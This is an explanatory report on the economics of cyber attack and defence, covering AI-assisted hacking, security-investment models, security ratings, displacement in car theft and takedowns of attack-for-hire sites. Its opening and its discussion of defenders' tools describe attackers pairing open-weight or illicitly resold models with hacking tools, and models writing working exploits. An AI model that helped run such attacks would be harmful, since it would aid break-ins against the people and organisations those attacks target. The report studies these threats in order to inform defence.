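The NCSC says reports of AI-assisted attacks have risen significantly since September 2026, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers use software designed for authorised testing that lets an AI model run hacking tools by itself. They connect it to cheap open-weight models or to models they buy access to from illegal resellers. They have knocked some services offline and broken into others.

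None of the flaws they used was new. This fits the work-averse criminals described by Allodi and colleagues, who kept using an old exploit for as long as it worked. AI has made each attempt faster and cheaper. Like the earlier fall from $500 to $5 per target, this makes it worth attacking people whom criminals used to ignore.

### Using up effort or removing a route

Carlini and colleagues contrast hard barriers with defences that work by making an attack tedious. They expect the latter to weaken, because a model can get through tedious steps quickly.

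For an attacker who can keep trying, the expected cost of a success is *C*/*p*, where *C* is the cost of each try and *p* is its chance of success. Suppose a defence lets one try in a thousand succeed, and each try takes $2,000 of an expert's time. A success then costs $2 million on average. If AI cuts the cost of a try to $20, that falls to $20,000, and the defender would have to cut the success rate to one in 100,000 to bring it back to $2 million. But if the defender removes the route altogether, *p* is zero and the attack fails however little each try costs.

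A flaw that Mythos Preview found in FreeBSD, another operating system, shows the difference. It let a stranger take over a server that ran NFS, a file-sharing service. The attacker first needed the server's identifier and start time, and guessing them could have taken up to four billion tries. The model found that the server would reveal the identifier, and a close estimate of the start time, in reply to a harmless request that needed no password. The need to guess had protected the server only by adding effort, and the shortcut removed most of that effort. If the owner had switched NFS off, the attack would have failed however much the attacker spent.

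Some attacks take computation instead of human labour. A long random key is as hard to guess as before, because an AI model can't try keys faster than an ordinary program can. The danger is a flaw in the software that uses the key, and Mythos Preview found several such flaws in widely used encryption libraries.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a barrier is absolute. Carlini and colleagues count shuffling a program's memory as a hard barrier, but their model repeatedly got past it on Linux by finding a second flaw that revealed where things were in memory. Shuffling might be better described as forcing the attacker to find two flaws instead of one, which helps less when flaws are easy to find. Linux did better against attacks from outside the machine. The model found many flaws that a stranger could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them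 into a working exploit. There may have been no way through, or this model may have failed to find it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures at Zero Energy could also have been taken as a sign of an absolute barrier, but the next model succeeded every time.

Even so, removing routes is the better investment when labour is cheap, and much of the NCSC's advice after Zero Energy is to do this. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* lists steps including cutting internet access for systems that don't need it, taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them, and using passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key that a user can't type into a fake website. Attackers will look for another way in, as Lukasik pointed out about disconnected machines, but they may not find many good ones. Of incidents at large organisations, 88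 per cent began with a public-facing application, phishing, a misused account or a remote-access service, according to the NCSC figures in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

### When defenders use the same tools

Fixing a flaw also removes a route for attackers, and AI has made that cheaper too. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws automatically. The seven finalists found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at about $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. AISI has also used several models to look for flaws in its own cloud systems, and reports that every model found something worth patching.

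Defenders have some advantages in this search. A software maker can examine its code before anyone else has a copy, and one repair can protect every customer against every attacker, however rich. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run. They cite fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Defenders now rely on fuzzers, though people once feared they would help attackers.

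A repair protects nobody until someone installs it. When Anthropic published its results in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. The company was also holding reports back while people checked them, to avoid swamping the maintainers. Publishing a repair can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Mythos Preview picked out 40 known Linux flaws that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half. The NCSC now tells organisations to patch exposed systems within hours.

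The evidence suggests that attackers will have the advantage for the next year or two. The computing cost of a simulated break-in is falling within months, while many organisations take far longer to replace old systems. Open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months, so the NCSC expects them to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Attackers using them would then not need to get round a company's safeguards. The claim that defenders will have the advantage in the long run is a forecast, and comes partly from a company that sells the tools. The contest and AISI's search of its own systems show that defenders can find and fix flaws cheaply, but neither measured whether fewer break-ins followed.

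The long-run benefits will also reach some systems sooner than others. A browser that updates itself overnight could be safer within a few years than it has ever been. The industrial devices that Dodson and colleagues tracked seldom received updates, so cheaper discovery of flaws does little for their owners unless they replace the devices or take them off the internet.

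## How much a defender should spend

Replacing an old device costs its owner money, as does every other way of removing a route of attack or slowing an attacker down, so the owner has to decide how much protection is worth buying. The usual starting point is a model from *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In it, Gordon and Loeb (2002) imagined a company with one set of information to protect, such as a customer list, and calculated how much extra security would leave it best off on average. In the cases they studied, the company should never spend more than about 37 per cent of the loss it expects.

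That ceiling assumes the attacker ignores the defences. If the attacker responds to them, the best budget can be nearly as large as the whole loss, or zero.

### Spending against a fixed threat

The model has four quantities:

- *v*, the vulnerability, is the chance that an attack succeeds against the security already in place.
- *L* is the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. If a breach would cost $1 million and there is a 50 per cent chance of an attack, *L* is $500,000.
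- *z* is the extra money that the company spends on security.
- *S*(*z*, *v*), the breach probability, is the chance that an attack succeeds after that spending.

If the company spends nothing extra, its expected loss is *vL*. If it spends *z*, its total cost is *S*(*z*, *v*)*L* + *z*, and it wants the *z* that minimizes this total.

In *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) illustrate the choice with an imaginary maker of household appliances. Losing one of its databases would cost $100 million, and the chance of a breach is 20 per cent, so the expected loss is $20 million. They assume that spending *z* million dollars divides the chance of a breach by 1 + *z*. The first million halves the expected loss, saving $10 million. The second million saves $3.3 million, the third $1.7 million and the fourth exactly $1 million. A fifth would save less than it cost, so the company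 should stop at $4 million and accept the remaining 4 per cent chance of a breach.

In general, the company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. Where that happens depends on the shape of *S*. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each dollar reduces the risk by less than the dollar before, and that no finite amount reduces it to zero. They then studied two families of curves:

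*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*

*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v*^(*αz* + 1)

Here *α* and *β* describe how much protection a dollar buys. On the power curve, *v*/(*αz* + 1)^*β*, each dollar removes a smaller share of the remaining risk than the one before, while on the exponential curve, *v*^(*αz* + 1), the share stays constant. If *v* is 0.75 and *α* is 1 on the exponential curve, for example, each unit of spending removes a quarter of the remaining risk.

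The 37 per cent ceiling comes from finding the *z* that minimises the total cost and dividing it by *vL*. On the power curve, this ratio is at most (*β*/(*β* + 1))^(*β* + 1). That is 25 per cent when *β* is 1 and 30 per cent when *β* is 2, and it approaches 1/*e*, or 36.8 per cent, as *β* grows. On the exponential curve, the maximum is 1/*e*.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling held for other curves. Baryshnikov and Lelarge, in separate work, each later proved that it holds whenever *S* is log-convex in *z* (recounted in Ebel and Mitra, 2023, *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*). Log-convexity means that no dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

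This condition is enough to keep the best budget, *z*, at or below 1/*e* of the original expected loss, *vL*. Suppose the last dollar of that budget removes a share *k* of the remaining risk. It must reduce the expected loss by exactly one dollar, so the remaining expected loss is 1/*k*. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a share, so *vL* was at least *e*^(*kz*)/*k*. The budget divided by *vL* is therefore at most *kz* · *e*^(−*kz*), which is largest when *kz* = 1, where it equals 1/*e*.

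The ceiling fails if later dollars do more than earlier ones. Suppose that a company expects to lose $100,000 through an old server, and that replacing the server for $95,000 would remove the risk completely. If half the money removes half the risk, the last dollar is as useful as the first, and the company should spend the full 95 per cent. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), constructed curves of this kind, on which the risk reaches zero once spending reaches some amount *b*:

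*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k* for *z* below *b*

Here *k* is a fixed exponent that sets the shape of the curve. After a small adjustment to keep the risk above zero, some of these curves meet all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions and still justify spending almost 50 per cent of the expected loss. If Willemson drops one smoothness requirement, the figure can come arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. His exception matters in practice because removing a route of attack often follows such a curve. For example, a company that has moved half its staff to passkeys can still be phished through the other half.

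Gordon and Loeb also found that a defender should not always spend the most on the most vulnerable information. If we set *α* = 1 and *L* = 10 on the exponential curve, spending pays only if *v* lies between about 3 and 89 per cent. At 95 per cent, the expected loss is 9.5, and the first unit of spending reduces it by a twentieth, or less than half a unit. On the power curve, however, the best budget keeps rising with *v*.

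Two limits of the model matter for defenders with powerful enemies. It excludes national assets and catastrophic losses, because an owner who faces ruin would pay more than the average loss to avoid it. It also holds the chance of an attack fixed, so security in the model can make attacks fail but cannot deter them.

In new work on budgets for AI-driven threats, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou again recommend that companies generally spend no more than 37 per cent of expected losses, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026). They suggest that executives update the probabilities and losses as threats change, but updating the chance of an attack does not model why it changes. Gordon (2025), in *Risk Matters*, acknowledged that AI brings game-theoretic complications, in which each side's best choice depends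 on the other's.

### When the attacker responds

Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who makes a choice too. They simplified a model of weapons allocation that dates from around 1951 at the RAND Corporation, a US defence research institute. The defender spends first. The attacker then sees the resulting chance of success per attempt, *s*, and decides how many attempts, *y*, to make. Each attempt costs *c* and success is worth *G*. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*y*, so the attacker chooses the *y* that maximises

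*G*[1 − (1 − *s*)^*y*] − *cy*

The first attempt adds the most to the chance of success, because later ones are wasted if an earlier one has already worked. If the first isn't worth its cost, none is. Setting the gain from a tiny first effort equal to its cost gives the point at which a rational attacker stops:

*s* = 1 − *e*^(−*c*/*G*)

When an attempt is cheap compared with the prize, the attacker stops once *s* falls to very close to *c*/*G*, where the expected gain from one attempt, *sG*, no longer covers its cost, *c*. This follows from the basic condition for an attack, *pG* > *C* + *qF*, with the punishment term left out (an attacker who expects punishment can include it in *c*). Ebel and Mitra call the spending that lowers *s* to this point the price of deterrence.

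In Ebel and Mitra's example, *v* is 0.75, the defender would lose 10 and the attacker would gain 10, and each attempt costs 1. The curve is *S* = *v*/(*z* + 1). The attacker makes the most attempts when the defender spends 2.15, and gives up when the defender spends 6.88, which lowers the chance of success per attempt to 9.5 per cent. Ebel and Mitra give both spending figures, and the rest of the table is calculated from their formulas.

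| Defender spends | Chance of success per attempt | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Defender's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | 9.3 |
| 1.74 | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | 8.6 |
| 2.15 | 24% | 3.7 | 63% | 8.5 |
| 4 | 15% | 3.0 | 38% | 7.8 |
| 6 | 11% | 1.1 | 12% | 7.2 |
| 6.88 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | 6.9 |

The number of attempts rises at first because an attacker who faces no real defence is likely to succeed within a try or two and has no reason to pay for more. Against a moderate defence, the same few tries would probably fail, but the prize is still worth a few more. As the defence improves further, each additional try adds too little to the chance of success to pay for itself, and the attacker cuts back. At the peak the attacker spends 37 per cent of the value of the prize. (This is 1/*e* again, for a similar mathematical reason.)

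In this model, money spent on better security isn't wasted even if attacks then double, because the chance of a breach falls with each row of the table.

A company that followed Gordon and Loeb would spend 1.74, which is 23 per cent of its expected loss of 7.5, and would expect the spending and the remaining risk to cost 4.5 in total. The true total would be 8.6, because the attacker would try 3.6 times instead of once. The company would do better to spend 6.88 and face no attack, although that is 92 per cent of the 7.5 and far above Gordon and Loeb's ceiling. If the company spent nothing, its expected loss would be 9.3 instead of 7.5, because the attacker can try again.

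Full deterrence is not always the best choice. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, show that the best budget is always either nothing, the full price of deterrence, or one particular amount in between. The best option can change abruptly. In another of their examples, the possible loss and the possible gain are both $100,000, an attempt costs $10,000, and the defender is on an exponential curve. The best policy is full deterrence while *v* is below about 80 per cent and no spending at all above it. Their formulas imply that the best budget drops from about $94,000 to nothing at that point. Above it, deterrence costs more than the expected loss from leaving the system as it is, and any smaller sum would buy too little protection to be worthwhile.

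Ebel and Mitra's attacker decides on the number of attempts in advance and pays for all of them, even if the first one works. Many real attackers can stop once they succeed. Such an attacker should keep trying as long as *sG* exceeds *c*, and with enough money will eventually succeed. In the example, the company that spent 1.74 would also lose the full 10. It would have done better to spend nothing, and much better to spend 6.5 and lower *s* to 10 per cent, at which point trying is no longer profitable. Moderate spending therefore looks even worse against such an attacker than in the table, unless the defender notices the failed attempts and responds.

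### How the price of deterrence changes

The stopping point depends on *G*/*c*, the value of the prize divided by the cost of an attempt. Deterrence costs more when attempts are cheaper or the prize is larger. The table shows how much more, calculated from the formulas with *v* = 0.75 and *α* = *β* = 1.

| *G*/*c* | Price of deterrence if *S* = *v*/(*z* + 1) | Price of deterrence if *S* = *v*^(*z* + 1) |
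|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 74 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 7,500 | 31 |

If a defender could double the attacker's cost per attempt, the ratio of the attacker's gain to that cost would fall from 10 to 5, and the spending needed for deterrence would fall by 3.7 on the power curve and 2.2 on the exponential one. Any measure that doubled the attacker's cost for less than that saving would be worth buying. Halving the attacker's gain, perhaps with good backups, would have the same effect.

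AI pushes the ratio the other way by making attempts cheaper. Suppose the cost of an attempt falls to a tenth of what it was and the defender's possible loss stays at 10. Deterrence then costs 74 on one curve and 15 on the other, both more than the whole loss, so the defender's cheapest option is to spend nothing and accept an almost certain breach. A defender with more to lose might still pay, because the price of deterrence depends on what the attacker would gain and doesn't rise with the defender's loss. A hospital that would lose 50 from a shutdown should pay 15 to deter a gang, even if the gang hopes for a ransom of only 10.

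When the prize is worth 10,000, the choice of curve matters more than anything else. Such a prize might be a state secret, or something that a criminal can attack very cheaply. If each attempt still costs 1 and the defender would lose as much as the attacker would gain, deterrence costs the defender three-quarters of that loss on the power curve, but about 0.3 per cent of it on the exponential curve.

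Evidence from ordinary companies would not show which curve is right. At spending of 6.88, an attempt has a 9.5 per cent chance of success on the power curve and about 10.4 per cent on the exponential one, and telling those apart would take thousands of attempts. The curves differ most where defences are strongest. At spending of 31, the chances are 2.3 per cent and 0.01 per cent, but few organisations have defences that strong or would publish how often attackers got through them.

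Researchers have chosen these curves mainly because they are convenient. Willemson warned that there was no reason to think any curve in Gordon and Loeb's two families matched a real system. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, made the model more realistic in other respects. In their version, attacks come in bursts and defences become obsolete unless the owner keeps paying for them, so the owner does better by spending more just after an attack than by following a fixed plan. But they kept Gordon and Loeb's type of breach curve and assumed that losses are no worse during a burst of attacks, the latter partly because there is too little public data on losses to estimate how they relate to bursts.

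In all these models, security spending reduces the chance that an attack succeeds rather than raising the attacker's costs. Willemson pointed out that it can do both, but that nobody had shown how to calculate the second effect from the amount spent. Researchers have since put prices on exploits and simulated break-ins, which helps to estimate *c*, but a defender would also need to know how much *c* rises for each extra dollar of defence.

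A cautious defender could use the models to find out which guesses affect the decision. If deterrence is worth buying on both curves, it doesn't matter which one is right. If it is worth buying only on the exponential curve, the defender should look for evidence that each additional dollar removes as large a share of the remaining risk as the first dollar did before committing to a budget. If it doesn't, the spending would achieve little.

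### Losses that fall on others

A breach often harms people who had no say in the security budget. If a payroll company loses its records, criminals can steal the identities of its clients' employees. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou call the company's own loss the private loss, everyone else's the external loss, and the sum of the two the social loss. A company that looks only at its private loss will spend less than is best for everyone together.

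Suppose the loss of 10 in Ebel and Mitra's example falls half on the company and half on its customers. Against a fixed threat, the company would spend 0.94, about half of the 1.74 that would be best for the company and its customers together. That is too low, but it still provides some protection.

The shortfall is much worse when the attacker responds to the company's spending. If the company does nothing, its own expected loss is 4.6, so it will not pay 6.88 to deter the attack. Spending less isn't worthwhile either, so it spends nothing. The company and its customers then lose a combined 9.3 on average, although spending 6.88 would have deterred the attack.

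A subsidy towards the full price could fix this only if it were at least 2.24, the least that would make deterrence worthwhile for the company. Customers would gain from paying the 2.24 themselves, since their expected loss would fall by 4.6. But each customer would prefer the others to pay, so a government or a large buyer may have to arrange the payment.

### Security ratings as signals

Ebel and Mitra's attacker knows *s* before deciding whether to attack. Suppose instead that the defender spends 6.88 but the attacker still believes that each attempt has a 75 per cent chance of succeeding. The attacker would make 1.9 attempts and succeed 17 per cent of the time. The defender's total cost would be 8.6, no better than if it had spent 1.74 and the attacker had known that. To get the full benefit of deterrence, a defender has to let attackers know that its defences are good, preferably without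 explaining how they work.

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) is introducing a public cybersecurity rating, mainly so that large companies can check the security of their suppliers. A company can earn three stars by declaring that it follows basic guidelines and having a security expert confirm this. Four stars require certification by an outside body, and five are for fields such as defence and critical infrastructure. A public register will list the companies that pass. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) extends Gordon and Loeb's model to include the rating.

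They assume that attackers check the register when choosing targets and skip some highly rated companies. In their simulation, a three-star rating multiplies the chance of an attack by 0.9, a four-star rating by 0.7 and a five-star rating by 0.5, on top of any effect of the security itself. They chose these numbers rather than measuring them. The system is too new for anyone to have compared attacks on rated and unrated companies. Even once data exist, a lower attack rate among five-star companies might only mean that they differ in other ways.

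The assumed deterrence also has very little effect on their results. Their typical company starts with an expected loss of 250,000 and must spend 60,000 to earn three stars. Their formulas give an expected loss of about 2,600 after that spending, before any deterrence, so a further 10 per cent cut in attacks saves only about 260. Companies join to avoid losing business. They go for three stars once about 11 per cent of the market uses the ratings, for four at 66 per cent and for five at 98 per cent. Each of these percentages would change by less than one point if the ratings deterred no attackers.

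The simulation is more informative about how companies would respond to the scheme. When Kanai and Matsuura lowered the cost of three stars from 60,000 to 50,000, more companies had reason to join, but none would gain by going on to four, because the extra customers no longer justified the larger increase in cost. They call this the checkbox compliance trap. In their model, the cheaper rating also comes with weaker security, which gives companies some reason to move up. A real subsidy for three stars could lower the price without lowering the standard, which by their formulas would make companies even less likely to go on to four.

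A high rating could plausibly deter criminals who choose among many possible victims, but they could also use ratings to find companies that are likely to be easier to attack. Kanai and Matsuura warn that a spy agency might take five stars as a sign that a company has something worth stealing, so the highest rating could attract more attacks than the one below it. They leave for future work whether attackers deterred by a rating move on to other companies.

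## Hardening targets and where blocked attackers go

An attacker who avoids a company with a five-star security rating may attack one with three stars instead. Criminologists call this displacement, which can be a shift to another target, time, place, method or kind of crime. If every blocked attack reappeared somewhere else, raising attackers' costs would help only those who paid for it. Much of the best evidence on how often displacement happens concerns car theft.

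### Changing the opportunity

Most crime policy tries to change offenders, by punishing or rehabilitating them. Ronald Clarke, who began this work at Britain's Home Office in the 1970s, proposed changing the situations in which they offend. His approach, situational crime prevention, assumes that people weigh up a crime, however roughly, before committing it. In 2003 Derek Cornish and Clarke sorted its methods into 25 techniques, in five groups of five. The computing examples in the table are not from their list.

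| Group | Everyday examples | Computing counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the effort | Steering locks, entry phones | Passkeys, prompt patching |
| Raise the risk | Street lighting, guards | Monitoring, decoy files that trigger an alarm |
| Reduce the rewards | Removable car radios, tags that spill ink on stolen clothes | Backups, encrypted files, deleting records nobody needs |
| Reduce provocations | Separate seating for rival football fans | Moderators who settle quarrels between gamers before one attacks the other's connection |
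| Remove excuses | Signs saying that shoplifting is stealing | Adverts warning would-be buyers that an attack service is illegal |

Target hardening, or making a particular target harder to attack, belongs to the first group. The first three groups change terms in the basic condition for an attack, *pG* > *C* + *qF*. Extra effort raises *C* and usually lowers *p*, extra risk raises *qF*, and smaller rewards lower *G*. Provocations and excuses have no symbol because the condition describes someone already willing to attack if it pays. They matter for a teenager who has just lost a game and half believes that knocking the winner offline is legal, but not for a spy acting on orders.

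### What immobilisers did to car theft

Measuring how well locks work is hard because people who expect burglars buy more locks. Vollaard and van Ours (2011) complain that most research on self-protection ignores this. If the people at greatest risk have the best locks, comparing homes with and without them makes the locks look less useful than they are. A fair test needs owners who got the protection for reasons unrelated to their risk.

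European car regulations provided one. An engine immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits when the key is not in the ignition, so thieves can't hot-wire the car. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in all new cars from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent in 1998. Whether a car had an immobiliser therefore depended mostly on when it was built, not on how worried its owner was about theft.

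In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) used Dutch records of car thefts from 1995 to 2008 to study 24 models, from the Suzuki Alto to the BMW 5-series. They calculated annual theft rates by model and age, and compared cars made before and after immobilisers became standard on each model. Each year, thieves took an average of 3.9 in every 1,000 cars without a standard immobiliser and 1.9 in every 1,000 with one.

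That gap exaggerates the benefit, because a thief who gives up on a new car and steals an old one raises the theft rate for old cars and lowers it for new ones. Van Ours and Vollaard estimated that thefts of unprotected cars rose by 26 per cent once protected cars were on sale, and that the immobiliser still cut thefts by 46 per cent after allowing for this. They treated differences in logarithms as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. Converted correctly, the rise is about 30 per cent and the fall about 37 per cent. The published version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the net fall at 40 per cent.

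The true amount of displacement could be anywhere from roughly zero to twice the estimate, but even at the upper end it would not have cancelled the benefit.

Immobilisers were also cheap, at about €50 each. Thieves took about one Dutch car in 200 each year, so a car that lasted 14.5 years had about a 7 per cent chance of theft during its life. Cutting that chance by 40 per cent prevents about one theft for every 34 cars, at a cost of €1,700 per theft prevented. Van Ours and Vollaard cite a British estimate that a vehicle theft costs society about €6,600.

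Thieves could still take a protected car by stealing the key from a jacket in a restaurant or hauling the car away on a truck. These methods take more time and carry more risk than hot-wiring, and only a minority of thieves seem to have switched to them. Thieves took about ten years to learn to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. Thefts of motorcycles, an obvious substitute for cars, had been falling since at least 1995.

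The protection was weakest for the cars that thieves most wanted. Thefts fell by about half in the two cheapest classes and by less than 30 per cent in the middle two. In the most expensive class, where theft had been about four times as common as in the cheapest, the estimated fall was about 15 per cent and could have been due to chance. These figures fit the account of police investigators, who said that someone who wants to joyride or get home after a night out takes whichever car is easy to steal, while a professional has a buyer for an expensive model and will go to more trouble to get it.

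It also mattered that the rule covered every new car. Morgan, Shaw, Feist and Byron compared countries where immobilisers spread at different speeds. According to a summary of their report by Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime, they found that immobilisers had little effect on car crime at first, because thieves switched to older cars, but a pronounced effect once most cars had them.

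Suppose a thief can tell which cars have immobilisers. If a fifth of cars have them, he looks at an average of 1.25 cars to find one without, compared with ten if nine-tenths have them. Early buyers therefore protect themselves but barely inconvenience thieves in general, and only later buyers make theft less worthwhile.

### Hidden trackers

Dutch thieves could guess which cars had immobilisers because number plates there show roughly how old a car is. Thieves have no such clue for Lojack, an American tracking device. Its radio transmitter is about the size of a deck of cards and is hidden in the car, with no sticker to show it is there. When an owner reports a theft, the company switches on the transmitter remotely, and searchers follow the signal.

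A tracker doesn't make a car harder to steal, and thieves can't tell which cars have one. Buyers therefore share the benefit of any fall in thefts with everyone else. Ayres and Levitt (1998) set out to measure this benefit in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*.

Lojack, a tracking device for cars, was introduced in Massachusetts in 1986 and served 12 markets by the end of 1994. Five years after it arrived in an area, only about 2 per cent of cars there had it, but car theft had fallen by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*. Crime was changing quickly in those years for many reasons, so these falls alone are weak evidence of Lojack's effect. Because the device reached different cities in different years, Ayres and Levitt could separate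 its effect from the national trend. They estimated that every three trackers in a central city prevented one car theft a year. Other crimes did not change appreciably, which suggests that thieves did not simply switch to them.

So few trackers could have such a large effect because stolen cars often pass through a chop shop, which breaks them up and sells the parts. If 2 per cent of cars have trackers, a shop that handles 50 a year has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64 per cent chance of receiving at least one, which is enough to lead the police there. A thief who steals a single car has only a 2 per cent chance of picking one with a tracker. Hidden protection on a few targets therefore works mainly against repeat offenders.

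But car owners have little reason to pay for a tracker. Ayres and Levitt calculated that the buyer received less than 10 per cent of the total benefit. Similarly, a company that guards its customers' data pays for security that mostly helps others.

Lojack later came to Mexico, but there thieves knew which cars to avoid. Starting with a trial in 1999, Ford fitted it free to particular new models in certain states, and dealers there advertised which models had it. In *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2008) found that thefts of the protected cars fell by about 55 per cent. But thefts rose in neighbouring states without Lojack, especially thefts of the same Ford models, which dealers there sold without the tracker. He found no significant change in distant states.

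Gonzalez-Navarro concluded in a 2008 draft that most of the thefts the trackers averted had moved to other cars. In the published version, *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013), he lowered the displaced share to 18 per cent, or 18 thefts elsewhere for every 100 prevented. A revision this large, by one researcher studying one programme, is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single estimate of displacement.

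Still, the two Lojack studies differ in the direction one would expect. Visible protection helps its owner and can push thieves towards the neighbours, while hidden protection spreads the risk over everything a thief might steal. (Visible protection does not always do harm. When the Dutch government required burglary-proof doors and windows in new homes, Vollaard and van Ours found no sign that burglars moved to older homes, or took up bicycle theft instead.)

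Herley's suggested phantom bank accounts would work like hidden trackers. If 3 per cent of the accounts for sale on a criminal market were traps, a thief who used 50 of them would have a 78 per cent chance of hitting at least one, and genuine account holders would benefit without doing anything. A public security rating is closer to Ford's advertising, because it shows attackers which targets are better protected.

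### How often crime moves

Blocked offenders can change several things about a crime.

| Kind of displacement | Car thief | Online attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Steals an older car | Phishes a company that still uses passwords |
| Place | Works in the next state | Rents servers in another country |
| Time | Waits until the guard goes home | Waits for a holiday weekend |
| Method | Steals the key first | Bribes an employee |
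| Kind of crime | Takes motorcycles | Gives up bank fraud for ransomware |

Some criminologists add a sixth kind, in which a new offender takes the place of one who has quit or gone to prison.

Protecting some targets can also reduce crime against others, an effect that Clarke and David Weisburd named diffusion of benefits in 1994. It can happen because offenders don't know where the protection ends, as with Lojack, or because the protection keeps away offenders who used to rob nearby targets on the same trip.

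Guerette and Bowers counted how often evaluations of situational crime prevention had found displacement or diffusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* describes their procedure. They started with more than 200 evaluations, of which 102 contained some check for either outcome, and these yielded 574 observations. Two reviewers independently judged whether each observation was consistent with displacement or diffusion. They found displacement in 26 per cent of observations and diffusion in 27 per cent. When displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime at the protected target.

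The count is useful evidence that crime doesn't always move, but it measures how often researchers saw displacement, not the share of crime that moved. A large shift counts the same as a small one. Evaluators also usually look nearby and at similar crimes, so they would miss a burglar who moved to another city or took up fraud. This biases the count towards too little displacement, though evaluators miss some diffusion for the same reason.

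Later meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of several studies, estimate the size of the change. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* examined crime in and around places where the police had concentrated their efforts. On average, crime fell in those places. It also fell slightly in neighbouring areas, but by too little to distinguish from chance. This supports the earlier count for movement over short distances, but is less reassuring about the internet, where all targets are equally far away.

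### Closing sites that sell attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Sites known as booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. Teenagers have used them to disrupt online school exams and to disconnect opponents from online games. Because booters sell openly so that customers can find them, researchers can observe what happens when police shut them down.

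On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. US and British police also arrested seven people in the operation. On 5 May 2023, US authorities seized another 13 addresses from 11 booters, nine of which had reopened after the first seizure.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) draws on unusually good data about what followed. Anyone who tried to visit a seized site landed on a page that the researchers ran, so they could count the visitors. Their findings are not flattering to the operation, even though some of the researchers had helped the police prepare it and might have wanted it to look successful.

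Of the 48 booters, 25 reopened at new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave reopened, half within 42 hours. The median time between registering a new address and getting the site running fell from eight hours in the first wave to two in the second. Some operators register new addresses months in advance. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that after an earlier FBI operation in December 2018, one booter moved to an address that had been registered in June but never used. Within three days, it ranked among the world's million most popular sites.

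Customers did not return as readily. Before the first wave, the sites that the FBI seized received a total of 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Their replacements settled at about 5,000, even though most had almost the same names. A booter can get a new address in hours, but its customers have to learn of it, open new accounts and trust that the police aren't running the site.

Vu and colleagues compared several counts to see whether attacks fell too. Two came from honeypots, machines that pose as the badly configured servers that many booters use. A booter sends such a server a small request that appears to come from the victim, and the server sends the victim a much larger reply. These attacks use an internet protocol called UDP. The security company Netscout supplied alerts from its customers about attacks over both UDP and another protocol, TCP. The last count came from the attack totals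 that booters advertise on their own sites.

The table shows the weekly counts around the first wave. The last column is calculated from the coefficients in the researchers' statistical models, which allow for trends and seasons.

| Source | Before | After | Raw fall | Fall after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots (UDP) | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot honeypots (UDP) | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
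| Netscout, UDP attacks | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Netscout, TCP attacks | 300,000 | 240,000 | 20% | 1%, not significant |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

The adjusted figures are rough. For the Hopscotch honeypots, the margin of error runs from a 3 per cent fall to a 62 per cent fall. Attacks also often decline around Christmas, and some of the counts fell significantly at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the fall as an upper limit on what the police achieved.

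Whatever its size, the effect lasted about six weeks at most. The second wave had no clear effect on attacks at all.

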